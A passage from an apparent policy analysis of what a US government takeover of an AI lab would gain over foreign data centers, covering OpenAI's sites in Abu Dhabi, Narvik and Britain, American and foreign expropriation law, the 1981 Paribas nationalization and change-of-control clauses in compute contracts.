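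A real project would probably control much less than the American total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so a government that took over all three would have had at most a third of that total. It could replace lost foreign sites by taking domestic chips from another company. Meta, for example, owned about 2.3 million H100 equivalents, more than the whole estimate for American-run compute abroad. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that around half of Meta's AI compute went to choosing the posts and advertisements people see.

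A project needs foreign sites least for its main training run, because the run works best in one place and the five largest data centers Epoch AI knows of are all American. The biggest, xAI's Colossus 2, has 1.2 GW of computing equipment. Even the 5 GW campus planned for Abu Dhabi would be too small for the run that Berg and Ho describe. Foreign sites could be more useful for the rest of a lab's research. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that labs spend more on experiments and other development work than on the final run, and some of that work can be done in smaller data centers.

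For sites that are still under construction, the project might not lose the chips. Europe 2031 points out that chip factories are already working close to their limit, so building more data centers in one region mostly changes where the chips go. If Washington stopped a data center in India before the chips arrived, it could send them to Texas instead. But the US is short of turbines and grid connections, so the project might have to wait a year or two for the power to run them.

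### Where the users would go

Inference is harder to give up, because people who use a foreign site still need the service after it closes. Suppose the project had taken half of the 12 million H100 equivalents in the United States at the end of 2025, leaving 6 million for everyone else. If all the work from American-run sites abroad had then moved to the remaining 6 million, demand for them would have risen by about 15%.

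There is little spare capacity to absorb that. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, and that by May 2026 the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year. The government would have to turn some users away, let prices rise further or give back some of the chips it had reserved for training. The run that Berg and Ho describe would make the shortage worse by leaving almost no American chips for customers for 100 days. The project would then want more foreign capacity for its users.

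Sources disagree about how much inference there is to move. Brookings cites the International Energy Agency's view that AI's energy use has "shifted decisively from training to inference", but also a joint report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute that found the trend unclear. Some inference also couldn't move to the United States. For example, a European hospital whose patient records must stay in Europe couldn't use a data center in Ohio, so it would have to find a local supplier or do without.

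## What a takeover of OpenAI would acquire abroad

OpenAI calls its data center programme Stargate and uses the name for sites in several countries. A related scheme, OpenAI for Countries, offers to help foreign governments build computing capacity and use the company's models. OpenAI doesn't own the buildings at any of the three foreign sites with the clearest public record, which are in Abu Dhabi, Britain and the Norwegian town of Narvik, though the shared name makes them look like property that would come with the company. The table shows the status of each site in late November 2026.

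| | Abu Dhabi | Narvik | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Building owner | Probably G42, which pays for construction | Nscale | Nscale |
| Chip owner | Not named | Nscale | Nscale, under the original plan |
| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle | Nscale | Not named |
| OpenAI's role | Joint operator | No lease; plans to rent through Microsoft | Possible tenant |
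| Planned power | 1,000 MW | 230 MW, perhaps 520 MW later | About 17 MW, perhaps 67 MW later (estimated from chip numbers) |
| Confirmed running | None | None | None |
| Status | First 200 MW almost finished in October | Under construction, with Microsoft as customer | Paused since April |
| Announced but unsigned | The other 800 MW, when OpenAI announced the project | OpenAI's lease of about half the site | OpenAI never took up the chips |

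OpenAI has also announced plans with local partners in India, South Korea and Argentina. For each, it matters most whether OpenAI has signed for capacity or only expressed interest. OpenAI uses the word "partnership" for very different things. *Introducing Stargate Norway* mentions the company's Norwegian plans alongside an agreement to put ChatGPT in Estonian secondary schools, which involves no data center.

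### Abu Dhabi: OpenAI as an operator

Stargate UAE is a 1 GW cluster inside a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi that Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates unveiled in May 2025. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building both. American firms will help operate the campus, and its compute is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Google.

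OpenAI has a bigger role in Stargate UAE than at the other two sites. *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), on the UAE president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae, names OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle as the cluster's operators and Nvidia as its chip supplier. G42 pays for the buildings. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. If the US government took over OpenAI, it would be running computers in a building owned by a company that another state's security chief controls.

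How much control a takeover would give the government depends on what "operate" means, which the announcements don't define. If OpenAI's staff manage the machines and decide which jobs run on them, the government would gain daily control of the cluster for as long as G42 kept the power on. If Oracle does all of that and OpenAI only sends it work, the government would get little more than a large customer account.

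It isn't clear who owns the chips either. UAE Preferred reports that Washington approved exports of advanced chips to G42, which suggests that G42 owns some of the chips in Abu Dhabi, but Oracle could still have bought those in Stargate UAE. If it did, the government would not acquire the building or anything in it by taking over OpenAI, except any copies of OpenAI's models.

No one has publicly confirmed that the first 200 MW is running. UAE Preferred gave the third quarter of 2026 as the target, and that quarter ended without a reported opening. In October El Colombiano described the first 200 MW as almost finished and quoted an executive of a state-owned AI company as saying that work "never stopped" during the war with Iran. On 26 October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave 2026 as the expected start. A comment article in The National a day later gave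 the same date but called the project's progress unclear. OpenAI had promised only 2026 in *Introducing Stargate UAE*, so the project could miss the third-quarter target and still be on time.

A planner should count the 200 MW as under construction until someone confirms that it has opened. It would be a useful but modest addition, supporting 165,000 to 250,000 H100 equivalents, depending on how much of the power goes to cooling. That is 9% to 14% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

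The other 800 MW is less certain. The partners hadn't finalized it when they announced the project, though G42 later said it expected to complete the whole gigawatt within three years. By The National's figures, the cluster at full load would use almost three times as much electricity as all the UAE's data centers use today, so it depends on power plants that Emirati state-backed companies are still building. It also needs chips, and the UAE can get advanced American ones without individual licences only until about April 2027.

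The remaining 4 GW of the campus is still only planned. Stan (2026) reports in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, citing a Reuters investigation, that Emirati planners now want to spread this capacity over several smaller sites because Iran has named Stargate as a target. None of it is OpenAI's under the terms made public so far, although the press often describes the whole campus as OpenAI's.

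### Narvik: the lease that OpenAI never signed

Narvik is a port in Arctic Norway with a cool climate and cheap hydropower. In July 2025 OpenAI announced a data center there with Nscale, a British company that rents out AI chips, and Aker, a Norwegian industrial group. They planned 230 MW of capacity, hoped to add 290 MW later, and aimed to install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Sam Altman said OpenAI had always wanted to bring Stargate to Europe if the conditions were right, and thought it had found them in Narvik.

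The announcement committed OpenAI to very little. Nscale and Aker would each own half of the site, and Nscale would design and build it. OpenAI wrote that it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", meaning a customer that agrees in advance to buy what a plant produces. Nscale (2025) announced that the two owners had committed about $1 billion to a first phase of 20 MW, less than a tenth of the announced 230 MW. The rest would follow as they found customers.

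Microsoft was the first big customer to sign, two months after the launch. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) puts Microsoft's agreement with the Nscale and Aker venture for capacity in Narvik at $6.2 billion. OpenAI kept negotiating. According to Quartz (2026), a source told CNBC that OpenAI wanted to lease roughly half of the site, but the two companies couldn't agree on terms.

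On 14 April 2026 Nscale (2026) announced that Microsoft would take more than 30,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips at Narvik in 2027. Much of the press reported that OpenAI had pulled out, but OpenAI said it was "moving ahead with our plans in Norway" and would get the computing power from Microsoft.

Both descriptions are partly right. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Renting Norwegian chips through Azure would count towards that sum, while a lease from Nscale would have been a new expense. Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe* also gives this as OpenAI's reason for preferring Azure. OpenAI may therefore end up using the same chips in the same building, but as Microsoft's customer, with no direct claim on Nscale.

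The ownership changed during the negotiations. In March Nscale absorbed the joint venture, and Aker, which had owned half of the site, became Nscale's largest shareholder. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* notes that the companies seem to have dropped the Stargate name around the time Microsoft took the capacity. Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV* reports that in July Nscale formed another company with Nordkraft, a regional energy group, to manage the facilities. An inventory based on the 2025 announcement would now be wrong about the owner, the customer and the name.

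Narvik won't meet its 2026 target. *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) reports that the builder has contracts for three buildings totaling 100 MW and plans to finish them in 2027. The article still describes OpenAI as a customer, but if the April accounts are correct, OpenAI can only be an indirect one. Nscale was still preparing to install the chips in late November, according to *Nvidia’s Grip on Nordic AI* (Teige, 2026).

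Some reports seem to suggest that part of the Narvik site is already working because they give figures for Glomfjord, a different Nscale site further south. The Business Times' *Microsoft scraps UK data centre deal with Nscale, Telegraph says* mentions a Norwegian "flagship site" with 6.4 MW running out of a planned 30 MW. ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода* makes clear that those figures are for Glomfjord. It also cites Nscale's share prospectus, which gives a total of 55 MW for all five of the company's working data centers, less than a quarter of what Nscale and OpenAI announced for Narvik alone.

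### Britain: a pause and a change of tenant

OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April, five days before the Norwegian announcement, and blamed energy prices and regulation. Nscale, also the landlord in Norway, was to rent OpenAI up to 8,000 Nvidia chips at first and perhaps 31,000 later. Another data center Nscale planned, at Loughton in Essex, was to run 23,040 chips on 50 MW. At that rate, OpenAI's chips would have needed about 17 MW at first and 67 MW at full size.

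It is unclear whether OpenAI could still get this capacity. ITPro, citing Bloomberg, reports that Google will rent the capacity OpenAI left free in London. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* places Google at a separate Nscale site in west London and adds that OpenAI is still exploring the British project. If ITPro is right, OpenAI would need to find or wait for a new site, but if IBTimes UK is right, it could perhaps resume where it stopped.

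Both retreats came after OpenAI had cut its spending plans. The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink* reports that the company's planned infrastructure spending had fallen from $1.4 trillion to about $600 billion by 2030. The smaller sum would still pay for many data centers, but it gave OpenAI a reason to use up its existing spending commitment to Microsoft before signing new leases.

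Microsoft has been leaving Nscale's projects too. In October the press reported that Microsoft had ended its contract for Loughton, where grid officials didn't expect to supply power until the 2030s. Loughton was never an OpenAI site, though the two British projects were part of the same package of American investments. Seglsten (2026), in *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt*, reports that in November Microsoft also declined an option to more than double its contract at Nscale's Texas site. The Narvik contract seems unaffected, but OpenAI's access to Narvik now depends on Microsoft staying, and so would a government's access if it took over OpenAI.

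### What the government would get from a customer

If the US government bought every share in OpenAI, in Norway it would acquire a contract with Microsoft. To use the chips in Narvik, it would send work to Azure, which would run it on hardware that Microsoft rents from Nscale. It would have no right to enter the building, choose the guards or remove the chips unless one of those contracts gives OpenAI that right. It also couldn't sell the site or borrow against it. Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO* reports that Nscale has already borrowed $1.4 billion against chips, for clusters in Norway and three other countries, and another $790 million for Narvik.

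The government would also inherit what OpenAI owes. The largest known debt connected with Norway is OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Azure, which is more than twice what the company raised in its record funding round in March. OpenAI will have paid some of it already, and most of the money will presumably buy computing in the United States. But OpenAI would still owe the unpaid balance after a change of owner, unless the contract provides otherwise. A government that wanted to move all the work to its own guarded site in the American interior could have to pay for both that site and Azure.

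Some of OpenAI's obligations are to other governments. OpenAI announced that the UAE would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide, and the IEEE blog reports that residents would get an enhanced version free. If the US government owned OpenAI, it would have to supply that service or tell the UAE that it would stop. The UAE also agreed to invest in Stargate sites in the United States, so a dispute over the Abu Dhabi data center could affect funding for the American ones.

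A customer can leave more easily than an owner can. OpenAI dropped a planned lease in Narvik before signing it and paused in Britain before taking the chips, so a government that wanted no foreign sites would have almost nothing to close or sell in Norway or Britain. Leaving would be harder in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI has agreed to help run the cluster and G42 is constructing the buildings for it.

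OpenAI's announcements are a poor guide to what a government project that wants foreign compute would receive. The three sites add up to about 1.25 GW in their first planned form, four fifths of it in Abu Dhabi, and public reports don't confirm that any of it is running. Even in Abu Dhabi, a takeover would give the government only a role in operating the machines, and it would have to work out from the contracts what that role allows.

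### What the contracts don't reveal

Those contracts are mostly secret. w.media's *After UK exit, Stargate pulls out of Norway data center deal* reports that OpenAI wouldn't tell CNBC how much capacity it had discussed in Narvik. The figure of one half therefore rests on a single unnamed source. OpenAI also hasn't said how much of Microsoft's Norwegian capacity it will receive, or whether Microsoft has promised it any particular amount. If the Azure agreement only requires Microsoft to supply computing, without specifying where, OpenAI has no more claim on Narvik than on any other Microsoft site.

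The announcements about the Abu Dhabi cluster omit the rent, the length of OpenAI's commitment and the name of the company that holds title to the chips. They also omit how OpenAI and Oracle divide the work, and who pays if the cluster opens late or an attack damages it. A planner can't value OpenAI's position there without these facts, and that position could be a net liability if OpenAI has guaranteed payments for capacity it can't use.

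Klassekampen's *Tek-herrenes norske eventyr* (2025) describes how Narvik's councillors were summoned to a special meeting about an unspecified industrial investment, where they had to sign a confidentiality agreement and hand back all their papers at the end. A researcher in Washington is therefore unlikely to learn the terms from the council.

More may become public when companies sell shares to the public. According to reports on the prospectus Nscale published in September, Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of its $103 billion in contracts. The remaining $15 billion or so could include a contract with OpenAI, but the figures suggest that OpenAI is not one of Nscale's main customers. The US government could find out sooner if it were negotiating to buy OpenAI, because it could insist on reading the contracts first, as any large buyer would. If it seized the company in a hurry,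 officials might not learn the terms until afterwards.

### If the company owned its sites

A takeover of Google would acquire far more physical property, because Google has built many of its own data centers abroad. In 2009, for example, it bought a former paper mill in Hamina, Finland, and turned it into a data center. A government that acquired the parent company would also acquire its subsidiaries, along with their data centers and the machines inside. It could then decide which customers to serve, replace the managers and stop buying equipment it didn't trust. It would also have to pay the local staff, taxes and electricity bills.

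Finland would still control the grid and the courts, but the government would deal with Finland directly as a property owner. In Narvik, the government would have to go through Microsoft and Nscale to deal with anyone in Norway.

Microsoft falls between OpenAI and Google, because it owns many of its chips but also rents a good deal abroad. At Sines in Portugal, the developer Start Campus owns the site and Nscale supplies the chips. Nscale has agreed to deliver more than 66,000 Rubin chips there for Microsoft from late 2027, in addition to 12,600 older ones, and is investing €465 million in a second building of 200 MW (Nscale, 2026). A government that took over Microsoft would get the right to use those chips for as long as the contract lasted. It would get the same right in Narvik without taking over OpenAI.

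The customer and the owner of a data center can also be parts of the same company. Google DeepMind trains the models, but its parent owns the data centers. If the government took only the lab, perhaps to avoid buying the search and advertising businesses, Google would keep the data centers and DeepMind would have to rent them. The government would then be in much the same position as if it had taken OpenAI. To get Google's foreign sites, it would have to take the parent company or buy the sites separately.

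## Choosing the legal form of a takeover and how far it reaches foreign property

The US government could take over a lab by acquiring the shares of its parent company, by seizing its assets, or by leaving the owners in place and giving the company orders. Any of these could give the same officials control of the lab's American servers. The choice matters much more for servers and other property abroad, because a foreign court that would ignore an American seizure order may still accept that a company has a new shareholder.

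### What American law requires

The main obstacle to a quick seizure is a 1952 Supreme Court decision, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies kept title to the mills, and their managers continued to run them under government instructions. The court still ruled against Truman, by six votes to three. No statute authorized the order, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947.

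A president who wanted to seize a lab's data centers, or to run the lab without buying it, would need authorization from Congress. The Defense Production Act originally let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The Act still allows priority orders, but these don't clearly let officials choose a company's managers or decide what it trains.

Even with a statute, the government would have to pay. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids it to take private property for public use "without just compensation", which usually means the market value on the day of the taking. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the company would cost about half the annual federal discretionary budget. Sanders's bill avoids this expense by calling its levy a tax, which isn't ordinarily a taking. Shareholders would surely argue that a one-time levy of half the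 stock is really a taking, and they might win.

The government can buy a company from willing sellers without any power to compel them, but it needs money from Congress. Giving the company orders costs less, because the government pays only for what it uses, unless its control becomes so extensive that a court treats it as a taking.

The lab's suppliers could receive such orders too. If an American cloud company did, a lab that had reserved chips from it might lose them without compensation. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output, and a customer lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. In *Omnia Commercial v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it, and so owed the customer nothing.

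### What control of OpenAI would mean

Buying most of a company's shares doesn't always give the buyer control. Since October 2025, OpenAI's business has belonged to OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors and can replace them at any time. When OpenAI adopted this structure, the foundation held about 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Both percentages have probably fallen since, because OpenAI has issued new shares.

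If the government bought out Microsoft and all the other investors, it would own roughly three quarters of OpenAI but still have no right to appoint the board. That right belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which has no shareholders to buy out. The foundation's directors could agree to give up the right, but they have a duty to use the foundation's assets for its charitable mission, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise them.

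Congress could instead take only the foundation's right to appoint directors. This might be the cheapest way to control OpenAI, and it would resemble the golden share in US Steel. The courts would have to decide what the right to choose OpenAI's board is worth.

While OpenAI remained a public benefit corporation with outside shareholders, the new directors would still have to consider those shareholders' interests, and a large investor could sue them for failing to. The government would also indirectly control OpenAI's subsidiaries, such as the Irish company that serves its European users. It wouldn't control Microsoft's data centers, even if it had bought Microsoft's whole stake in OpenAI.

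### Why a seizure order stops at the border

Courts usually recognize a government's seizure of property in its own territory but give no effect to its seizure of property elsewhere. Lord Templeman illustrated the rule with railways in *Williams and Humbert Ltd v W. & H. Trade Marks (Jersey) Ltd* (1985), a decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. If the British government claimed the line from London to Newhaven and the line from Dieppe to Paris, it would own the English line, but the French line would stay with its existing owner.

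American courts have applied the same limit to foreign governments. In *Republic of Iraq v. First National City Bank* (1965), Iraq sued the estate of King Faisal II for $55,925 and 4,008 shares of a Canadian investment trust held at a New York bank. The king had died in the Iraqi revolution of July 1958, and five days later the new government ordered the confiscation of everything the dynasty owned. The Second Circuit ruled against Iraq. It would not question a seizure of property inside Iraq, but it would enforce a seizure of property in New York only if that was consistent with American law and policy, and it held that confiscation was not.

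*Extraterritorial Expropriations* (1980), a law review article, defends the limit against two commentators who doubted that it had survived a 1964 Supreme Court decision.

An American seizure would raise the same problem in reverse. If Congress transferred every Google data center to the Energy Department, the department would own the ones in Ohio, but a Finnish court would probably still treat the one in Hamina as Google's. Compensation would make the transfer look fairer, but Lord Templeman's rule applies whether or not the owner is paid.

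An alliance might not help a government reach property abroad either. During the Second World War, the Dutch government in exile in London issued a decree claiming movable property in England, including a Dutch bank's gold. In the litigation that reached the Court of Appeal as *Bank voor Handel en Scheepvaart N.V. v. Slatford and Another* (1952), the trial judge refused to give the decree effect, although Britain and the Netherlands had been wartime allies.

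A host government can make an exception. When the United States recognized the Soviet Union in 1933, it accepted the Soviet claims to the American assets of nationalized Russian companies. The Second Circuit explained that this agreement brought the seizures into line with American policy, so American courts would enforce them. Finland could make a similar agreement about Hamina, but Washington would then be relying on Finland's consent rather than its own statute.

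The Iraqi case also shows how a court might locate property that has no obvious location. The judges located a bank balance by asking which country's courts could make the bank pay, and on the evidence only American courts could. A lab's claims to foreign computing power are often contracts, and a court might apply the same test to them. OpenAI's expected access to chips in Narvik depends on Microsoft, an American company, so a US court could perhaps transfer OpenAI's rights even though the chips are in Norway. Rights under a contract with Nscale or G42, which are not American companies, would be harder for a US court to transfer.

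### Why a transfer of shares reaches further

Lord Templeman gave his railway example in a dispute about Dry Sack, a sherry sold by the English company Williams & Humbert. Rumasa, a Spanish holding company owned by the Mateos family, controlled Williams & Humbert and several Spanish banks. In June 1983 Spain took all the shares in Rumasa and its Spanish subsidiaries by statute. Spain said the group's reckless expansion threatened the economy, and it promised the family a fair price. It didn't take the shares in Williams & Humbert directly, because Rumasa already owned them.

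Rumasa's new managers then had Williams & Humbert sue in England for the Dry Sack trade mark, which they alleged the family had diverted to a company in Jersey. A second lawsuit sought $46 million that had allegedly gone missing from one of the banks. The family wanted to argue that by granting these claims an English court would be enforcing a Spanish expropriation. The trial judge held that it obviously made no difference who owned the shares. The Court of Appeal agreed by two votes to one, and the House of Lords agreed unanimously.

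They reasoned that the property itself hadn't changed hands. If Britain took all the shares in an English company that owned the railway line from Dieppe to Paris, the company would still own the line. Similarly, the US government could acquire the shares of Google's parent, Alphabet, and control the Hamina data center through Alphabet's subsidiaries. Seizing the shares of a Finnish subsidiary directly would be riskier, because a Finnish court would probably treat those shares as property in Finland. Lord Templeman added that France could still expropriate the railway. Finland would have the same power over the data center.

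German courts are less willing to treat the company as separate from its shareholders. After 1945 they dealt with companies that communist governments had expropriated without payment but that still had property in West Germany. They developed the split theory, under which such a company becomes two. The state controls the one that owns the property inside its territory, and the former shareholders keep the one that owns the property outside it. The reasoning is that a state could otherwise avoid the territorial limit by seizing shares instead of buildings.

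If Congress took an American lab's shares without paying, the old shareholders could ask a German court to recognize them as the owners of the lab's German data centers. Even if they lost, customers and lenders might not know for years whose instructions to follow. Full compensation would greatly weaken the argument for splitting the company in this way.

Control of a parent company also doesn't guarantee that a foreign subsidiary will obey. In 1965 the US Treasury ordered the American truck-trailer maker Fruehauf to stop its French subsidiary from fulfilling a contract for trailers to be exported to China. Fruehauf owned about two thirds of the subsidiary, but the French directors went to court, and the judges appointed a temporary administrator who carried out the contract. A host state's courts could do something similar if Washington, as regulator or owner, ordered a local subsidiary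 to cut off its customers.

| | Acquire the parent's shares | Seize the assets | Give the company orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Agreement with the sellers, or a statute | A statute | Existing law for some orders, a new statute for full control |
| Compensation | Agreed price, or market value if compulsory | Market value of the property | Payment for goods and services, more if the orders amount to a taking |
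| Foreign subsidiaries | Come with the parent, except perhaps under the German rule | Probably stay with the old parent | Same owner, and must also obey local law |
| Foreign leases | Continue, unless the contract provides otherwise | Usually need a new agreement | Continue |
| Equipment abroad | Stays with the company that owns it | Stays with its old owner unless the host state agrees | No change of owner |

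### How part of Paribas escaped nationalization

A large weakness of acquiring the parent company is that the government gets only what the parent still owns on the day the shares change hands. France ran into this problem after François Mitterrand won the presidency in May 1981 with a promise to nationalize major industries and private banks. One target was Paribas, an investment bank with interests in more than 40 countries. Its board had already feared a left-wing government around the elections of 1977, when, according to the company history *Compagnie Financiere de Paribas*, it set up ventures in four other European countries to move capital out of French jurisdiction.

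Paribas's foreign businesses depended on being private. Jacques de Fouchier, a former head of the bank, warned in a June note that Paribas's Brussels affiliate, the fourth-largest bank in Belgium, would suffer if Belgians came to see it as an arm of the French state. The Sénat later published the note with its hearings. Paribas also held 20% of the New York investment bank A.G. Becker. Ira Wender, who ran Becker, told Multinational Monitor (1981), "You don't take a foreign state as a partner, you do business with it."

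Pierre Moussa, the chairman of Paribas, suggested a compromise in which the state would take the bank's French business but only 20% of a new company that held its foreign business. *An unacceptable face* (White, 1981) reports that Moussa thought he had made an impression on the finance minister, Jacques Delors, an old friend. But the bill that went to parliament on 17 September covered the whole bank, with only a promise to sell the foreign holdings later.

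Moussa already had another plan, which Brooks (1981) describes in *Paribas, France's Largest Bank, Rocked by Asset Stripping Scandal*. He moved the formal ownership of almost $200 million of foreign assets from the French parent to its Swiss subsidiary, Paribas-Suisse. He also moved the parent's shares in Paribas-Suisse to other subsidiaries. Then in October a Swiss company called Pargesa offered $420 million for Paribas-Suisse.

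The French national library's catalogue entry for *Documents sur Pargesa Holding SA* describes Pargesa as a company created to take in Paribas's Belgian and Swiss assets. Pargesa's backers were mostly friends of Paribas. *Demise*, a history of A.G. Becker by a former member of the firm, mentions reports that they included Becker, Power Corporation of Canada, a Belgian holding company and Volvo's finance arm. Paribas had held stakes in both Becker and Power Corporation.

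Delors forced Moussa to announce that Paribas opposed the bid, but the parent no longer held the shares, so Pargesa bought 60% of Paribas-Suisse anyway. The Swiss business had made up nearly 40% of Paribas's international holdings. White reports that the Brussels affiliate also escaped, and that the government then intervened drastically to stop the rest of the group from following. Time's *The bankers' flight back* notes that the National Assembly approved the first takeovers, by 332 votes to 154, only after Paribas-Suisse was out of reach.

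Moussa resigned in October after his board disowned him. In December Dumont, Beaudeau and colleagues (1981), in *Proposition de résolution tendant à la création d'une commission d'enquête*, called for an inquiry that would propose ways to undo the transactions. But Brooks found that the government couldn't show any wrongdoing in the separation itself. The government instead prosecuted Moussa over older currency dealings, and the courts acquitted him. The takeover became law in February 1982, about four months after Pargesa's bid. Paribas bought back its Swiss bank only years later, after returning to private ownership.

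France lost control of these businesses more than it lost their value, since Pargesa had paid for the shares. That might be tolerable when the business is a bank, but a government that wanted computing power would be worse off, because it couldn't quickly buy a working data center with the money while chips and power were scarce.

### What the Constitutional Council said about foreign subsidiaries

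The takeover took until February partly because opponents had challenged it before France's Constitutional Council. They argued that the state couldn't give a nationalized company's new managers powers over property abroad. The Council disagreed in *Loi de nationalisation* (1982). It reasoned that the companies had their headquarters in France and that their managers' powers necessarily extended to everything the companies owned. Any obstacles the managers met in another country would be a practical fact that didn't limit what the French parliament could decide. This is close to Lord Templeman's reasoning, but the decision doesn't bind foreign courts.

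The government had expected obstacles, so three articles of the bill let the managers sell foreign subsidiaries and branches where local laws or practices made it necessary. The council struck these articles down because they left the decision entirely to the managers, with no rules or supervision. Under the French constitution, parliament has to set the rules for moving a business from public to private ownership.

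The new draft required a government decree for each sale. According to the Assemblée nationale's *2e séance du 26 janvier 1982* (1982), the committee handling the bill considered this constitutional but preferred to drop the articles to avoid another challenge. The Senate's committee thought dropping them was dangerous. In *Rapport fait au nom de la commission spéciale*, Dailly, Chérioux and Fourcade (1982) called disputes abroad inevitable and predicted that the government would be tempted to let managers sell illegally. They wanted parliament either to write proper rules at once or to give up nationalizing particular subsidiaries.

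An American statute wouldn't be subject to the same constitutional rule, but officials might still need to sell a foreign data center within weeks because its host state or customers wouldn't accept the US government as owner. Congress could authorize such sales in advance and specify who approves them and how the proceeds are used.

The council also rejected the compensation formula, which stopped the whole law from taking effect. Half of the price depended on average share prices from 1978 to 1980, not adjusted for inflation. The other half depended on book value and profits, excluding subsidiaries' assets and profits. A company that kept much of its business in subsidiaries could therefore receive far less than an otherwise similar one. A US takeover that undervalued a lab's foreign subsidiaries would invite the same objection under the Takings Clause.

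Minority shareholders in the subsidiaries got nothing, because the council found that their legal rights hadn't changed and any loss was hypothetical. The council also allowed the government to leave out banks with majority foreign ownership, since taking them might cause international difficulties.

### Acting quickly, and why rented chips are different

The Paribas case suggests that a government should secure foreign subsidiaries before it announces a takeover. That is difficult in the United States because a compulsory takeover needs a statute, and Congress debates bills in public. A president acting alone could surprise a lab, but might lose in court under *Youngstown*. A negotiated purchase makes this easier because the parties can talk in private and the lab can promise not to sell or move anything before the deal closes.

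If Congress did use compulsion, it could apply the law to everything the company owned on an earlier date, such as the day the bill appeared. American courts might then cancel transfers made after that date, but a Swiss or Finnish court might let an honest buyer keep what it had paid for. Freezing sales at the start, with penalties for American directors who allowed one, would be more effective. The freeze would have to cover subsidiaries at every level, because Delors pressed the parent company while other companies in the group held the shares.

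These precautions would matter most for a company like Google, which owns valuable sites abroad. They would also matter for model weights, because a lab could license its weights to a foreign subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary, much as Moussa moved assets to Switzerland on paper before the bank changed hands. The government would still get the original weights when it took the parent, but the subsidiary's buyer might have a legal claim to use a copy. Officials could forbid the transfer with export controls if they acted in time.

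A lab can't sell chips it rents, and a freeze on the lab's property wouldn't bind the landlord. If OpenAI gave up a reservation before a takeover, the landlord could offer the space to another customer, as Nscale did in Narvik, and the government couldn't recover that capacity by cancelling a share sale. If the reservation was still in force when the government acquired OpenAI's shares, OpenAI would remain the tenant, and the landlord could object only if the contract or local law gave it that right.

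## Getting consent from landlords, cloud suppliers and lenders

Many contracts include a change-of-control clause that gives a landlord, supplier or lender the right to object. The clause usually defines control and specifies a trigger, such as the sale of most of the company's shares. When the trigger occurs, the company must notify the other party, which can consent or refuse. A party that refuses may be able to terminate the contract or, if it is a lender, demand repayment.

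A sale of shares usually needs no consent unless the contract has a change-of-control clause. An anti-assignment clause, which stops a company from transferring its contract to someone else, matters more if the government takes the contract itself instead of the shares.

### What OpenAI agreed with CoreWeave

The fullest public text is CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which Sam Altman signed in May 2025. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said that September that its contracts with OpenAI were worth about $22.4 billion in total (CoreWeave, 2025).

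The agreement defines control as "more than 50% of the voting interests". Altman's proposed 5% stake would fall well short of that, and even Sanders's 50% would be one share short. A golden share would probably not count either. Other contracts define control more broadly, as the power to direct a company's management and policies by any means. Soft nationalization could meet that definition without any shares changing hands, if the government had enough vetoes and board seats.

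OpenAI can transfer the whole contract without CoreWeave's consent in a merger, acquisition or sale of nearly all its assets. It can also transfer the contract to an affiliate, a term that includes any entity that controls OpenAI. If the government held most of the votes in OpenAI, it could perhaps move the contract to one of its own agencies.

The next sentence of the agreement is redacted. The one after it reads, "Customer's consent to any change of Control shall not be unreasonably withheld." OpenAI is the customer, so this seems to let OpenAI object to a new owner of CoreWeave. Nothing in the visible text lets CoreWeave object to a new owner of OpenAI, but the redacted sentence might. American securities rules let companies redact terms that they treat as confidential and consider immaterial to investors, but such a term could still matter a great deal to a government buying OpenAI.

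Keeping the contract wouldn't entitle the government to a secure site. If OpenAI asks for stricter security than the agreement requires, CoreWeave must provide it unless that is impracticable, but can charge its costs plus a margin. The agreement also limits OpenAI's use of the chips to "the business operations of Customer and its Affiliates". It is at least arguable whether that covers weapons research by an agency that owns OpenAI.

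### What Anthropic's filing adds

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, disclosed more contracts in October. It lists possible nationalization among the company's political risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Most of the contracts with known locations are for American sites, but they show how much suppliers' obligations can vary.

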